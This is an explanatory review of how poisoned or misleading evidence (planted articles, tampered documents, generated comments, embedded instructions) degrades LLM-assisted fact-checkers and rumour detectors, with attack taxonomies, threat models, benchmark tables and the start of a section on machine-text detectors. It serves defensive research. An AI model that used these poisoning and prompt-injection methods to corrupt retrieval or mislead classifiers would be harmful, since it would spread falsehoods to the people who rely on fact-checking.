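# Defending LLM-assisted classifiers against poisoned or misleading evidence

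## What is an evidence-based classifier, and how can its evidence be poisoned?

An evidence-based classifier is a program that labels a text, for example as "false", "hateful" or "rumour", after reading it together with accompanying material, called evidence. The evidence may be comments under a post, web pages, or documents found by a search. Researchers began using evidence because the text alone often reveals too little. Publishers of malicious content learn to disguise it, and a well-written false claim looks much like a true one.

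Relying on evidence also exposes a classifier to attack, because anyone who can post a comment or put up a web page can change what the classifier reads, and sometimes its label, without editing the text being classified. Poisoned evidence is evidence that someone plants, alters, repeats or deletes in order to change the label. Misleading evidence is a broader term for any evidence that points to the wrong label, including honest mistakes. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do part of the classifying, and they also let an attacker write convincing evidence in bulk.

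### The task

Wan, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Risk of Evidence Pollution for Malicious Social Text Detection*, state the task in a form that fits most systems of this kind. Write $s$ for the text, $c_1, \dots, c_m$ for the $m$ items of evidence and $y$ for the label. The classifier estimates

$$p(y \mid s, c_1, \dots, c_m;\ \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights that training has set, and it outputs the label with the highest probability.

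One common form is the social-media detector, which takes a post and the comments under it. In the plainest design that Wan and colleagues tested, an encoder model (a smaller language model, such as BERT or DeBERTa, that developers train to output labels and not to write text) turns the post into a vector, a long list of numbers, and turns each comment into another. The program adds up the comment vectors, places the sum next to the post's vector and feeds both into a small network that scores the labels:

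$$h = \mathrm{enc}(s)\ \Vert\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{enc}(c_i), \qquad p(y \mid s, c_1, \dots, c_m;\ \theta) \propto \exp(\mathrm{MLP}(h)).$$

The double bar joins the two vectors end to end, and MLP is the small network. The sum weights all comments equally, so a comment that appears five times counts five times, and nothing in the input marks a missing comment. Other detectors give comments different weights. dEFEND, from 2019, computes how strongly each comment relates to each sentence of the post.

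Adding comments raised BERT's accuracy by an average of only 0.78% across ten datasets, and DeBERTa's by 0.56%. On two of the rumour datasets, BERT did better without them.

A fact-checker, the other common form, has to find its evidence first. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) uses the best-known testbed, FEVER, which holds more than 185,000 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia. A FEVER system looks up relevant Wikipedia pages, picks sentences from them and compares those sentences with the claim. It then gives the claim one of three labels: supported, refuted or not enough information. The main system that *Fact-Saboteurs* attacks compares only the five best-ranked sentences with the claim. Some newer benchmarks use finer scales, with labels such as "mostly true" and "half true".

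A fact-checking model can hardly do without evidence, because its parametric knowledge (what it has stored in its weights) ends roughly where its training data end. That knowledge does not include last week's news, for example.

Many current systems find evidence by turning the claim and every sentence in a large collection into vectors, then fetching the $k$ sentences whose vectors are closest in direction to the claim's. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) explains that a planted passage must therefore resemble the claim closely enough for the search to fetch it, and also read well enough to move the classifier towards a particular wrong label. Comments planted under a social-media post usually don't have to pass a search, because the detector reads whatever comments are there, up to some limit.

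### Where a language model comes in

An LLM can play several roles in such a classifier. As the judge, it receives the text and the evidence in a prompt and returns a label. When the evidence consists of documents retrieved by a search for the question, this is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Wan and colleagues prompted two older models, Mistral-7B and ChatGPT, as judges without further training, and the best of them scored 26.9% below dEFEND on average. Partly for this reason, many studies still use small trained models as judges. Other studies use stronger LLMs. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for fact-checking with poisoned documents, uses GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

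An LLM can also run the search. Wang and colleagues built an agent to collect evidence for their benchmark. It chooses a source (the open web, Wikipedia, news sites or Reddit) and a query, reads the results, and either searches again or stops. They instructed it to look for counter-evidence when the collected evidence becomes one-sided.

An LLM can also write the evidence itself. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes how some developers have a model simulate how users might react to a new post, which has few or no comments. These simulated comments can mislead a classifier even without an attacker, because models make things up.

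An attacker can also use an LLM to write poisoned evidence, even if the classifier doesn't use one. Qazi and colleagues used the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to write five fluent false sentences for every claim in their training data, while a small DeBERTa model gave the verdicts.

### The bottled-water rumour

In a hypothetical example, a post falsely claims that a company has recalled its bottled water, so the correct label is "false". Of the nine comments on the post, seven doubt the claim and two endorse it. One of the endorsers may have confused two brands, which would make that comment misleading but not poisoned. A classifier that relies on the comments will probably get the label right, because most of them doubt the claim.

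Real classifiers respond to wording and relevance rather than counting votes, and one detailed comment can outweigh several short ones. The tally is still good enough to show what each manipulation does.

| Manipulation | Effect on the bottled-water case | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Without six of the doubting comments, one doubt faces two endorsements | Power to remove other people's comments or documents |
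| Repeat | Six more copies of one endorsement bring the count to eight against seven | An account |
| Rephrase | An LLM turns three doubts into endorsements: five against four | Power to edit or replace existing items |
| Generate | An LLM writes six new endorsements: eight against seven | An account, or a website that the search covers |
| Tamper with decisive facts | A real recall notice about another brand now carries this brand's name | Edit rights on the original, or a place to publish the altered copy |
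| Embed instructions | A comment that poses as an official notice tells the judge to disregard the other comments | An account, and a judge that may follow instructions in its evidence |

Some of the attacks in the table are much more practical than others. Wan and colleagues, who tried thirteen variants of the first four, consider deletion hard to carry out because of platform rules, and repetition easy for a platform to catch by matching text. Rephrasing other people's comments is also difficult, because an outsider normally can't edit them. Generation avoids these problems, though human readers may spot generated comments more easily than lightly rewritten ones.

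Tampering is best suited to documents. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, the attacker starts with real news or institutional material and changes only the details that determine the verdict, such as a name, quantity, date or causal link, leaving the style and apparent source intact. Embedded instructions work differently. They exploit the fact that an LLM receives its instructions and its evidence through the same channel of text, so they need not mention bottled water at all.

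An attacker can also either hide the truth or assert a falsehood. Abdelnabi and Fritz call these camouflaging and planting, and they tend to produce different errors. If the decisive sentences are removed or made irrelevant, a fact-checker mostly answers "not enough information". To change the verdict from "refuted" to "supported", the attacker has to supply evidence that supports the claim. Both have happened on Wikipedia, where people have deleted political scandals and someone changed the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied". An attacker can also hide evidence without deleting it. Wei and colleagues list attacks that flood a search with jamming documents, which make the useful ones harder to reach.

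### What evidence poisoning is not

In the formula, evidence poisoning changes $c_1, \dots, c_m$, and possibly their number, but not $s$ or $\theta$. In two related attacks, the attacker changes $s$ by rewording the post or $\theta$ by corrupting the classifier's training data.

Researchers have studied the rewording of claims far more than attacks on evidence. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 53 attacks on fact-checkers, of which 38 alter or invent the claim and 13 act on the evidence. Rewording is restricted to attackers who control the text. *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020), an early study of malicious comments, points out that an attacker who is not the publisher cannot change an article's title or body after publication. Commenting requires only a user profile. Readers also forgive slang and sloppy grammar more readily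 in a comment than in an article, so the attacker has more freedom in wording it.

An attacker who wants to corrupt the training data must be able to influence what the developers collect, and the attack damages the classifier before it receives the text to be classified. In one variant, the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data, and the trained classifier fails only when that pattern appears.

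Poisoned evidence can also act through $\theta$ when the classifier is trained on it. Qazi and colleagues added their false sentences to the collection that supplied evidence for training, and tested the classifier on evidence from the clean collection. Their figures therefore describe the effect of learning from bad examples, and do not carry over directly to a sound classifier that is given a poisoned web page for the first time.

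### Access and knowledge

An attacker with "replace" access can change or remove existing evidence, while one with "add" access can only put new items beside it. Abdelnabi and Fritz found that camouflaging needs replace access, but planting can succeed with add access alone, even when the original evidence remains in view. This is a problem for defenders because almost anyone can add evidence. A newspaper's archive or a government site may be hard to break into, but an attacker can spread the same story across many other sites. Qazi and colleagues recount that Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker could place material in Wikipedia snapshots and other widely used datasets for under 60 dollars, by exploiting expired domains and the timing of edits.

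Attackers also differ in what they know about the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows its weights and can tune each comment against it directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither the weights nor the design. Le and colleagues assumed that a black-box attacker could not even query the target. Their attacker trains a substitute detector, writes comments that fool it and hopes that they fool the target too. Le and colleagues trained both detectors on the same dataset, arguing that reliably labelled fake news is scarce and mostly public. Sharing the data favours the attacker somewhat. Abdelnabi and Fritz were stricter about the final step. Their attacker never saw the model that gave the verdict, although in some trials the attacker had the same search model as the defender.

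An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and shapes the evidence to get past it. If a platform removes duplicates, for example, the attacker uses an LLM to word each endorsement of the water rumour differently. Testing a defence only against attackers who ignore it is therefore a fairly easy test.

### Two places to defend

Wan and colleagues divide defences by where they act. A data-side defence inspects, removes, annotates or ranks the evidence before the classifier uses it. In the formula, this means applying a function $D$ to the evidence, so that the model estimates $p(y \mid s, D(c_1, \dots, c_m);\ \theta)$. For the water rumour, $D$ might drop comments that look machine-written, attach a note that no recall notice exists, or place the company's statement above an anonymous account.

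A model-side defence doesn't filter the evidence but changes the classifier. Developers can change how it combines evidence, for instance by having it give one verdict per comment and taking the majority. They can also change its parameters $\theta$ by training it on correctly labelled examples that contain poisoned evidence.

A filter has to judge individual comments correctly, and it helps the attacker if it removes honest doubts along with planted endorsements. A vote can work without identifying any poisoned comment, as long as the attacker controls too few votes to win. A developer can use both methods together.

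### How researchers measure the effect

Suppose a classifier reads 100 posts, 20 of which are false rumours. It flags 25 posts, and 15 of those flags are right.

Accuracy is the share of correct labels. The classifier gets 15 rumours and 70 ordinary posts right, so its accuracy is 85%. A program that never flagged anything would still score 80%, which is why most studies also report F1. This measure combines precision (15 of 25 flags are right, or 60%) with recall (15 of 20 rumours caught, or 75%):

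$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67.$$

The program that never flags anything scores zero. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the same figure across all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a frequent one. Here it is 0.78.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well a tool ranks items. Wan and colleagues use it for tools that try to tell machine-written comments from human ones. Here, AUC is the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen machine-written comment a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. If it does so in 80 of 100 such pairs, the AUC is 0.80; random guessing gives 0.50. AUC does not depend on the threshold for labelling a comment "machine-written", but F1 does, so a tool can have a respectable AUC and a poor F1.

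Calibration error concerns confidence. Moderators may want to act on confident verdicts and pass doubtful ones to a person, and that works only if the stated confidence means something. The usual version, expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\, \lvert \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \rvert,$$

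where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ verdicts. If a classifier gives 100 verdicts at 90% confidence and 80 are correct, the error is 10 percentage points.

Clean accuracy is accuracy when nobody has poisoned the evidence. If clean accuracy is 80% and poisoning reduces accuracy to 60%, the loss is 20 percentage points, or 25% of the starting value. Both measures appear in the literature, so it is worth checking which one a figure uses. Wan and colleagues report what remains as a share of the original, averaged over datasets, which would be 75% in this example. Qazi and colleagues report the relative loss in F1 and, for defences, a recovery rate, which is the share of the loss that a defence reverses. Applied to accuracy, a defence that raises 60% to 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 lost points, or 75%. If the same defence lowers clean accuracy from 80% to 76%, its users lose four points whenever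 nobody is attacking, which may be most of the time.

The poisoning ratio is the share of the evidence shown to the classifier that the attacker controls. Wang and colleagues give each classifier three documents and replace none, one, two or all of them, for ratios of 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. If an attacker adds six comments to the nine genuine ones under the water rumour, the ratio is 6 out of 15, or 40%. The attacker's share of the whole collection can be far smaller. On one of the datasets that Qazi and colleagues used, false sentences made up 7.4% of the collection but as much as 35.2% of the search results, because the attacker had written them to match the claims. The ratio does not count deletions. If the attacker deletes six doubting comments from under the post, the ratio is zero because the attacker wrote none of the three that remain, even though endorsements now outnumber doubts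 two to one.

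## How much damage does poisoned evidence do, and do stronger models resist it?

In laboratory tests, poisoned evidence often cuts a fact-checking model's accuracy by more than half, and a single planted sentence can cause most of the loss. Researchers measured this on encoder models in 2022 and have since tested LLMs of very different ability. The more capable LLMs were often no more resistant.

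### Planted articles and hidden facts

In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) added false articles to the Wikipedia passages that three fact-checking systems search. They gave each FEVER claim as a headline to Grover, a language model trained on news, which wrote ten articles per claim. The correct label for every test claim was "refuted" or "not enough information", so a successful attack usually moved the verdict to "supported".

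| System | Accuracy on original evidence (%) | With one planted sentence | With the full attack | With planted evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGAT | 70.8 | 34.1 | 29.0 | 23.4 |
| CorefBERT | 73.1 | 34.8 | 28.6 | 21.2 |
| MLA | 75.9 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 29.1 |

CorefBERT lost 38 points to one planted sentence and 44 to the full attack. The harm came mostly from what the planted sentences claimed, and much less from the loss of the useful sentences they pushed out. When Du and colleagues swapped the planted sentences for random ones from Wikipedia, accuracy fell by about 7%, compared with about 30% under the attack.

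Claims without good evidence either way were the easiest to attack. MLA's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 31.9% on "not enough information" claims, but only from 78.7% to 71.8% on refuted claims. Wikipedia usually still supplies a sentence that contradicts the planted one when a claim is refuted, but not when there isn't enough information. A rumour about something that happened this morning is similarly vulnerable, because there may be no reliable account yet.

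The attack also worked outside Wikipedia. On a set of scientific claims, one system's score for labelling claims from paper abstracts fell from 51.0 to 25.6, although Grover's articles did not resemble scientific abstracts. On refuted COVID-19 claims, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 69.4%, barely above the 67.6% a program would get by always choosing the most common label. Crowd workers who looked for machine-written sentences among the evidence found only 23.6% of them.

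The experiment favoured the attacker in some ways. Grover received the exact wording of the claim, which a real propagandist may not know, and for about 20% of the claims it copied that wording into the article. Du and colleagues also assumed that a planted article would turn up in the search if it mentioned the right names.

Abdelnabi and Fritz compared planting evidence with hiding it, using KGAT as their main target. KGAT correctly labelled 89.0% of true claims before the attack. That share fell to 39.6% when the attacker replaced characters in the relevant sentences with near-identical ones that the model could not process, a change human readers can't see. Another version paraphrased the sentences to omit the decisive detail, which reduced the share to 51.0% without introducing anything false.

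Both tricks work only if the attacker can replace the original sentences. When those sentences stayed in the collection, accuracy remained above 88%. The strongest planting attack, however, cut accuracy on refuted claims from 71.2% to 38.4% even with the originals still in the collection, and removing them hardly helped the attacker. For a simpler version of the same attack, accuracy was 51.2% with the originals and 49.2% without them.

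A smaller experiment on 150 true claims may explain why planting works so well. One claim was that Fox 2000 Pictures had released the film *Soul Food*. Abdelnabi and Fritz planted three sentences that credited Columbia Pictures instead, and the model received all three alongside the one correct sentence. It still answered "supported", with 86% confidence. Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that the model relied on whichever sentence agreed with the claim and gave little weight to the rest, rather than being robust to planted evidence. If so, the same tendency explains the failures on false claims, where the attacker supplies the only sentence that agrees.

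### Fact-checkers that split the claim

Many newer fact-checkers are agentic, meaning an LLM plans the work. It breaks a claim into smaller questions, searches for evidence on each and combines the answers. This should make poisoning harder, because a false passage about the whole claim may be irrelevant to a narrow question such as who first published the story.

*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li et al., 2025) tested poisoned evidence on two agentic systems, DEFAME and InFact, and on a simple system that searches once with the whole claim. All three used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Each claim had an average of 823 pieces of web evidence, so poisoning 1% means adding about eight short passages per claim.

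The researchers compared several attacks. In PoisonedRAG (Zou and colleagues, 2025), an LLM writes false passages about a target question, and the attacker attaches the question to each passage so that the search will find the passage. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) cites a success rate of more than 90% for PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG systems. Fact2Fiction, He and colleagues' own attack, splits the claim roughly as an agentic fact-checker would and plants evidence for each part.

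| System | PoisonedRAG, 1% poisoned | PoisonedRAG, 8% | Fact2Fiction, 1% | Fact2Fiction, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 42.4 | 57.4 | 43.4 | 65.7 |
| DEFAME | 33.5 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 63.6 |
| InFact | 35.8 | 45.3 | 46.0 | 59.9 |

The figures are the percentages of previously correct verdicts that the attack reversed, from "supported" to "refuted" or the other way round. Splitting the claim helped against PoisonedRAG, which at 8% poisoning reversed 57.4% of the simple system's verdicts but 42.4% of DEFAME's. Most of this advantage disappeared when the attacker split the claim too, and at 1% poisoning InFact did slightly worse than the simple system. Reversals understate the harm, because if any wrong verdict counts, Fact2Fiction at 8% poisoning succeeded on 74.7% of claims against DEFAME and 77.0% against InFact.

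Fact2Fiction also exploits the explanations that fact-checkers publish with their verdicts. The attacker submits the claim, reads which evidence the system relied on, and aims the false material there. When He and colleagues stopped using the explanations to decide where to concentrate their passages, the attack's success rate against InFact at 1% poisoning dropped from 46.0% to 33.6%. The advantage of using the explanations shrank as the number of passages grew, because an attacker with enough passages could cover every question anyway. Designers face a tradeoff, since the same explanations let honest readers check the verdict.

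Here too, planted passages made up a far larger share of what the classifier read than of the collection. With 1% of the collection poisoned, they were 64.8% of what DEFAME retrieved and 25.4% of what InFact retrieved. Yet the attack reversed slightly more of InFact's verdicts than DEFAME's. A poisoning ratio is useful for comparing levels of attack on one system, but it is little help in judging which of two systems is safer.

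Embedded instructions were comparatively ineffective. They reversed up to 40.0% of the simple system's verdicts, but at most 22.3% of DEFAME's and 16.1% of InFact's. A similar pattern appears in newer tests with better models.

### Four procedures, the same three documents

The GPE benchmark allows a closer comparison because every system receives the same evidence. Wang and colleagues collected 638 claims about politics, celebrities, science, medicine, history and everyday matters, mainly from fact-checking sites, news outlets and official bodies. Each claim has one of six labels (true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or uncertain), which human annotators confirmed or corrected. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

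The attacker can replace any number of the three documents that come with each claim. Two of the attacks, fact tampering and embedded instructions, appeared in the bottled-water example. The others use newly written text. FakeGPT-style passages are fluent, persuasive and lead towards a wrong verdict, while PoisonedRAG-style documents argue for a specific wrong label, usually the opposite of the correct one.

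Wang and colleagues ran four verification procedures on two LLMs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4:

- Direct is a single request. The LLM reads the claim and the documents and returns a label.
- RAFTS has the LLM write an argument for the claim and one against it, using the documents. A judging step then decides between them.
- SAFE breaks the text into separate facts and checks each one. For the water rumour, it might check whether a recall took place and, separately, whether it involved this company.
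- STEEL assesses the evidence in several stages before it reaches a verdict. Its designers built it to search the web repeatedly, writing new queries when the evidence was too thin, but in this comparison it received the same three documents as the others.

The table gives the percentage of claims for which each procedure chose exactly the right label. The number after each attack is how many of the three documents were poisoned.

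| Attack | DeepSeek, Direct | DeepSeek, RAFTS | DeepSeek, SAFE | DeepSeek, STEEL | GPT-5.4, Direct | GPT-5.4, RAFTS | GPT-5.4, SAFE | GPT-5.4, STEEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 49.8 | 46.2 | 52.5 | 50.2 | 51.7 | 49.2 | 53.9 |
| FakeGPT, 1 | 46.1 | 39.2 | 28.8 | 39.5 | 46.2 | 27.3 | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| FakeGPT, 2 | 35.3 | 35.0 | 21.2 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 29.0 |
| FakeGPT, 3 | 11.6 | 21.6 | 4.7 | 17.7 | 4.2 | 15.4 | 3.8 | 13.8 |
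| PoisonedRAG, 1 | 39.3 | 43.4 | 28.4 | 38.2 | 37.9 | 14.1 | 21.2 | 35.9 |
| PoisonedRAG, 2 | 37.9 | 33.1 | 23.0 | 32.8 | 29.9 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 31.7 |
| PoisonedRAG, 3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 3.4 | 19.4 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Fact tampering, 1 | 39.2 | 31.5 | 27.1 | 30.6 | 38.7 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 32.9 |
| Fact tampering, 2 | 30.4 | 26.5 | 16.6 | 22.7 | 33.2 | 7.1 | 11.0 | 17.1 |
| Fact tampering, 3 | 8.8 | 12.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 18.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
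| Embedded instructions, 1 | 47.5 | 49.4 | 39.5 | 52.5 | 40.9 | 22.3 | 27.1 | 52.5 |
| Embedded instructions, 2 | 37.8 | 47.0 | 35.4 | 49.2 | 7.5 | 17.1 | 13.2 | 53.3 |
| Embedded instructions, 3 | 1.9 | 21.9 | 2.0 | 29.2 | 1.9 | 14.6 | 2.8 | 42.8 |

Accuracy generally falls as the attacker takes over more documents. For instance, the accuracy of Direct on DeepSeek drops from 52.7% to 39.2%, 30.4% and then 8.8% as fact tampering affects one, two and then three documents. The third tampered document causes the largest drop, 21.6 points, so one remaining untampered document helped this procedure considerably, even when two others contradicted it.

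By contrast, a single tampered document took RAFTS on GPT-5.4 from 51.7% to 9.2%, below random guessing, even though two honest documents remained. The drop is partly due to strict scoring. On a second scale, which gives partial credit for a label close to the correct one, the same attack took RAFTS from 82.5 to 61.4 out of 100, so many of its errors must have been near misses. Building an argument for each side from conflicting documents may push the judging step towards the middle labels.

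Checking facts one at a time gave no general protection either. SAFE compares each small fact with the same contaminated documents, so the planted error is still present when it checks the relevant fact. On DeepSeek, SAFE had the lowest accuracy of the four procedures under nearly every attack.

Switching to GPT-5.4 did not make the procedures more robust. Across the 48 combinations of procedure, attack and number of poisoned documents, GPT-5.4 was more accurate in 11, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 35, and they tied in two. Their best scores on clean evidence were almost the same, 53.9% and 52.7%, so comparing them on clean documents would not have revealed the difference.

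### Why STEEL resists instructions but not tampering

When two of the three documents were poisoned with embedded instructions, STEEL's score on GPT-5.4 fell only from 53.9% on clean evidence to 53.3%. Direct's score fell from 50.2% to 7.5% under the same attack.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the separation between STEEL's stages. An early stage can recognise a passage that reads like an order and can hold back doubtful evidence. The step that chooses the label doesn't work from the raw documents, so an instruction hidden in one of them can't reach it directly. Direct lacks this separation because the model reads the hostile instruction and chooses the label in a single step. DEFAME and InFact also divide the work into steps, which may partly explain why embedded instructions did poorly against them.

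A stage that looks for suspicious instructions will miss a tampered document, because the document contains none. In the bottled-water example, the altered recall notice is relevant and appears official, so its false brand name passes to the final step with the rest of the extracted facts. On GPT-5.4, STEEL's accuracy under tampering fell to 32.9%, 17.1% and 6.3%.

Tampering was the most damaging attack overall. With all three documents poisoned, accuracy under tampering averaged 9.2% across both models and all procedures, compared with 14.6% under embedded instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection. Protection against prompt injection therefore doesn't address the more damaging attack. To counter tampering, a defender would have to notice that a decisive detail is wrong.

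The extra processing also uses more tokens (the word fragments in which LLMs read and write). On clean evidence with DeepSeek, Direct used about 2,000 tokens per correct verdict, STEEL 2,890, RAFTS 4,280 and SAFE 8,430. With three tampered documents, these figures rose to between 14,000 and 72,000, mainly because few verdicts were still correct.

Wang and colleagues ran each configuration once. With 638 claims, sampling error alone is about four percentage points either way for a score near 50%, so small differences between procedures could be due to chance. The fall from 52.7% to 8.8% is far too large for sampling error to explain.

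With three poisoned documents, no honest document remains, so the procedure has nothing to weigh the false evidence against. It can be right only if the model learned the answer in training, detects an inconsistency, or finds a detail that the attacker failed to change. A low score in this case shows how much the model relies on its documents over its training. The results for one or two poisoned documents better show how well a procedure handles conflicting evidence.

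### Does a better-informed model resist?

A model that can answer a question correctly on its own could in principle still do so when given a document that contains a wrong answer. The RAGSTRESS benchmark tests this. Yang and colleagues started from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and turned each question into a short reference article that gives the correct answer. Claude 3 Haiku, a small LLM, then wrote twelve corrupted versions of every article, bringing the collection to 182,546 documents.

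There are four kinds of corruption, each at three levels of severity. The first replaces the correct answer with a wrong one. The second keeps the correct answer but adds a statement that a different answer is right. The third inserts a mistake into a number, and the fourth adds irrelevant text; both leave the correct option marked. Five models answered 700 questions under fifteen conditions, with five retrieved documents at a time. Choosing one of four options is a form of classification, though the task is not fact-checking.

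| Model | No documents (%) | Clean documents | Wrong answers | Contradictions | Everything mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 74.7 |

When the five models are given documents, their scores differ noticeably only if the documents are wrong. With clean documents, even Llama 3.1 8B, which answered fewer than half the questions correctly without any, scored within two points of the others.

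Models' accuracy without documents did not predict their accuracy when the documents contained wrong answers. Qwen3-32B scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 without documents, by 83.1% to 78.6%, but with wrong answers in the documents it scored 29.9% against Opus's 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest accuracy without documents and still dropped to 52.2%, so it must have got at least a third of the questions right without documents but not with them. DeepSeek R1, which its developers trained to reason at length before answering, did about as badly as Sonnet.

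Opus 4.6, the newest of the five models, was clearly the most robust to poisoned evidence. Its advantage seems to lie in how it weighs its memory against the documents it is given. Developers have to test this separately from what a model knows, because greater knowledge did not explain the advantage. Five models are too few to say what produces it.

Moderately assertive contradictions did the most harm to Sonnet, which scored 41.1% on them, compared with 55.7% when the added statement was hedged and 56.1% when it was bold and unqualified. Qwen, Llama and R1 showed the same pattern less clearly, and Opus's score barely changed. Hedged statements may be too weak to mislead a model, and bold ones may make the conflict too obvious, but the experiment doesn't establish this. An LLM assigned the severity levels, and no human checked whether the "moderate" statements were less conspicuous than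 the "obvious" ones. Even so, testing a defence only on blatant falsehoods can miss more harmful ones.

Opus scored 95.0% in the mixed condition, where about 79% of the retrieved passages were corrupted, but only one of the four kinds of corruption removes the correct answer. The other three leave it alongside a mistaken number, irrelevant text or a rival claim. An attacker who wanted to change the answer would be unlikely to leave it in view so often, so the score is less reassuring than it seems next to GPE's results with two poisoned documents out of three.

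Yang and colleagues present the benchmark as a way to compare systems, not to forecast real failure rates. The models' training data probably included many MMLU questions, which would inflate their scores when they answer without documents. Two of the five models belong to the same family as the model that wrote the corruptions, and nobody has yet repeated the test with corruptions from a different writer. The prompt also included no warning that the documents might be wrong.

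### How bad is the evidence on the open web?

Experiments usually insert false evidence directly into the collection, skipping the work of getting a page published and ranked. The figures above therefore describe what happens once a classifier can retrieve poisoned evidence. They don't measure how often that occurs, and estimates of it vary considerably.

*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measured how existing Reddit posts, rather than planted evidence, affected fact-checking by eight LLMs. The models judged 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, with and without Reddit posts about each claim, and their answers were compared with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Without the posts, the models were right between 57% and 75% of the time. Every model did worse with the posts, including the two reasoning models, but human annotators coped well with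 the same material.

Most of the Reddit posts did not mislead GPT-4. When Zeng and colleagues showed it the posts one at a time, 11.1% led it to a wrong verdict, 16.4% helped it reach the right one, and it treated the other 72.5% as unrelated. Seven in ten claims had no misleading post. These labels are specific to GPT-4, and different posts might mislead a person or another model. Reddit also represents the whole web poorly, since a real fact-checker could read newspapers and official records as well.

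Du and colleagues had earlier found that ordinary web content was much less of a threat than Grover's articles. When they added 74 million documents from English-language news since 2018, KGAT's accuracy fell only from 70.8% to 67.1%, whereas Grover's articles lowered it to 29.0%. The search found matching news for almost every claim, but few of the sentences were close enough to the claim to be included in the evidence.

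The choice of claims probably explains much of the disagreement. A typical FEVER claim concerns the year an annual wrestling event began, and hardly anyone has a motive to spread falsehoods about that. Claims by presidential candidates attract partisans on both sides. Du and colleagues made this point about their own result, but added that a language model can produce any amount of false material even about an obscure subject.

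Deliberate manipulation of trusted sources is well documented. Du and colleagues report that the Croatian Wikipedia had a pro-nationalist bias for at least ten years. They also cite a 2019 report by Bush and Zaheer on disinformation among Bing's top search results. Abdelnabi and Fritz describe campaigns that mixed verified and unverified items in "evidence collages" to influence journalists and the authorities.

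These cases show that false material gets into places where fact-checkers look and can stay there for years, but they do not measure how many automated verdicts it has changed. Fact2Fiction notes that anyone can now submit a claim to bots such as @Grok and @AskPerplexity on X and receive a verdict with its reasons, which is the access its attack needs. The paper tested the attack on stored copies of web evidence, so its success against a live search engine, where a planted page must compete for a place in the results, remains unmeasured.

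## Can filters remove machine-written or anomalous evidence?

Stronger models don't reliably resist poisoned evidence, so a defender may prefer to remove it before the classifier reads it. Anyone who needs dozens of false comments or articles will probably have an LLM write them, so one kind of filter flags machine-written text. Other filters flag anomalies, such as passages that resemble one another too closely, but none of these filters checks whether a statement is true.

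### How a detector scores a text

An LLM writes by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one, usually a likely one. People choose words to fit what they mean, so they pick unlikely words more often. A zero-shot detector uses this difference without training on examples of machine-written text. It runs the text through an LLM, not necessarily the one that wrote it, and records how probable each token was, given the tokens before it.

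Probability alone is a poor guide to whether a machine wrote a text, because it also depends on the subject. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a GPT-4 text about a capybara that works as an astrophysicist. The subject is so odd that, without the user's prompt, a detector rates the text as improbable and therefore human.

To correct for this, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, compare each token with the alternatives available at the same point:

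1. An LLM reads the text and gives, for each position, a probability for every token that could stand there.
2. The program draws alternative tokens from those probabilities, 10,000 for each position by default, without changing the preceding text.
3. It adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in the real text, and does the same for each sampled set.
4. It subtracts the samples' average, $\tilde\mu$, from the real text's total and divides the result by the samples' standard deviation, $\tilde\sigma$.

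$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}$$

The program labels a text machine-written if its score exceeds a chosen threshold. Bao and colleagues found that scores were typically near 3 for machine-written passages and near 0 for human ones. The method caught 87% of stories written by ChatGPT while flagging 1% of the human-written stories.

Suppose a text begins "The company has recalled its bottled", and the LLM gives "water" a probability of 80%, "juice" 15% and "tea" 5%. The natural logarithms are −0.22, −1.90 and −3.00, and their probability-weighted average is −0.61. "Water" is 0.39 above the average and "tea" is about 2.4 below it. One such word can't show that a machine wrote the text, since people write "water" too, but the score adds up these differences over the whole text.

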